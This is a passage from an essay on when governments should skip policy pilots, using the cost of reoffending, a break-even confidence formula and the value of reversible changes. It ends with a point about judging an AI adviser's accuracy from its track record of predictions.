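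Delay can also cost more than a failed reform. Gilbert puts the cost of reoffending in Britain at around £18 billion a year, and notes that the government launched its 2014 probation reform without a pilot. Suppose a different reform would cut that cost by 5%, or £0.9 billion a year. Waiting two years for the results of a small pilot would cost almost £1.8 billion, several times the £467 million that taxpayers lost when the government ended the probation contracts early.

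Of course, the government wouldn't know beforehand that the reform worked. Let *B* be what the country gains during those two years if it launches a good reform at once, and *H* what it loses if the reform is bad. Leaving aside the cost of the pilot, launching at once is the better bet only if the chance that the reform is good is above

*H* / (*B* + *H*).

If *B* is £1.8 billion and *H* is £2.7 billion, the government should skip the pilot only if it is more than 60% confident. If the reform were hard to undo and a failure would cost £7.2 billion, the government would need to be more than 80% confident. A worse existing policy makes *B* larger, so the government needs less confidence to skip the pilot.

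This supports Scott's preference for reversible changes more than his preference for small ones. A government can reasonably move fast with a policy it can cancel next month, such as a new bus timetable, but it should be much slower to demolish a village. Small steps can also mislead, because some policies work only at full size. For example, a bus lane that covers only one block won't save anyone time.

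The formula also needs a figure for how often the AI's advice is right, and a government can't take that from the AI's own confidence. Officials can build a record by having the AI predict the result of each trial and comparing the prediction with what happens. If the AI predicts well for several years, they could shorten the trials for similar policies. They would still have little reason to trust it on an unfamiliar kind of policy, or in a crisis unlike anything in its record.
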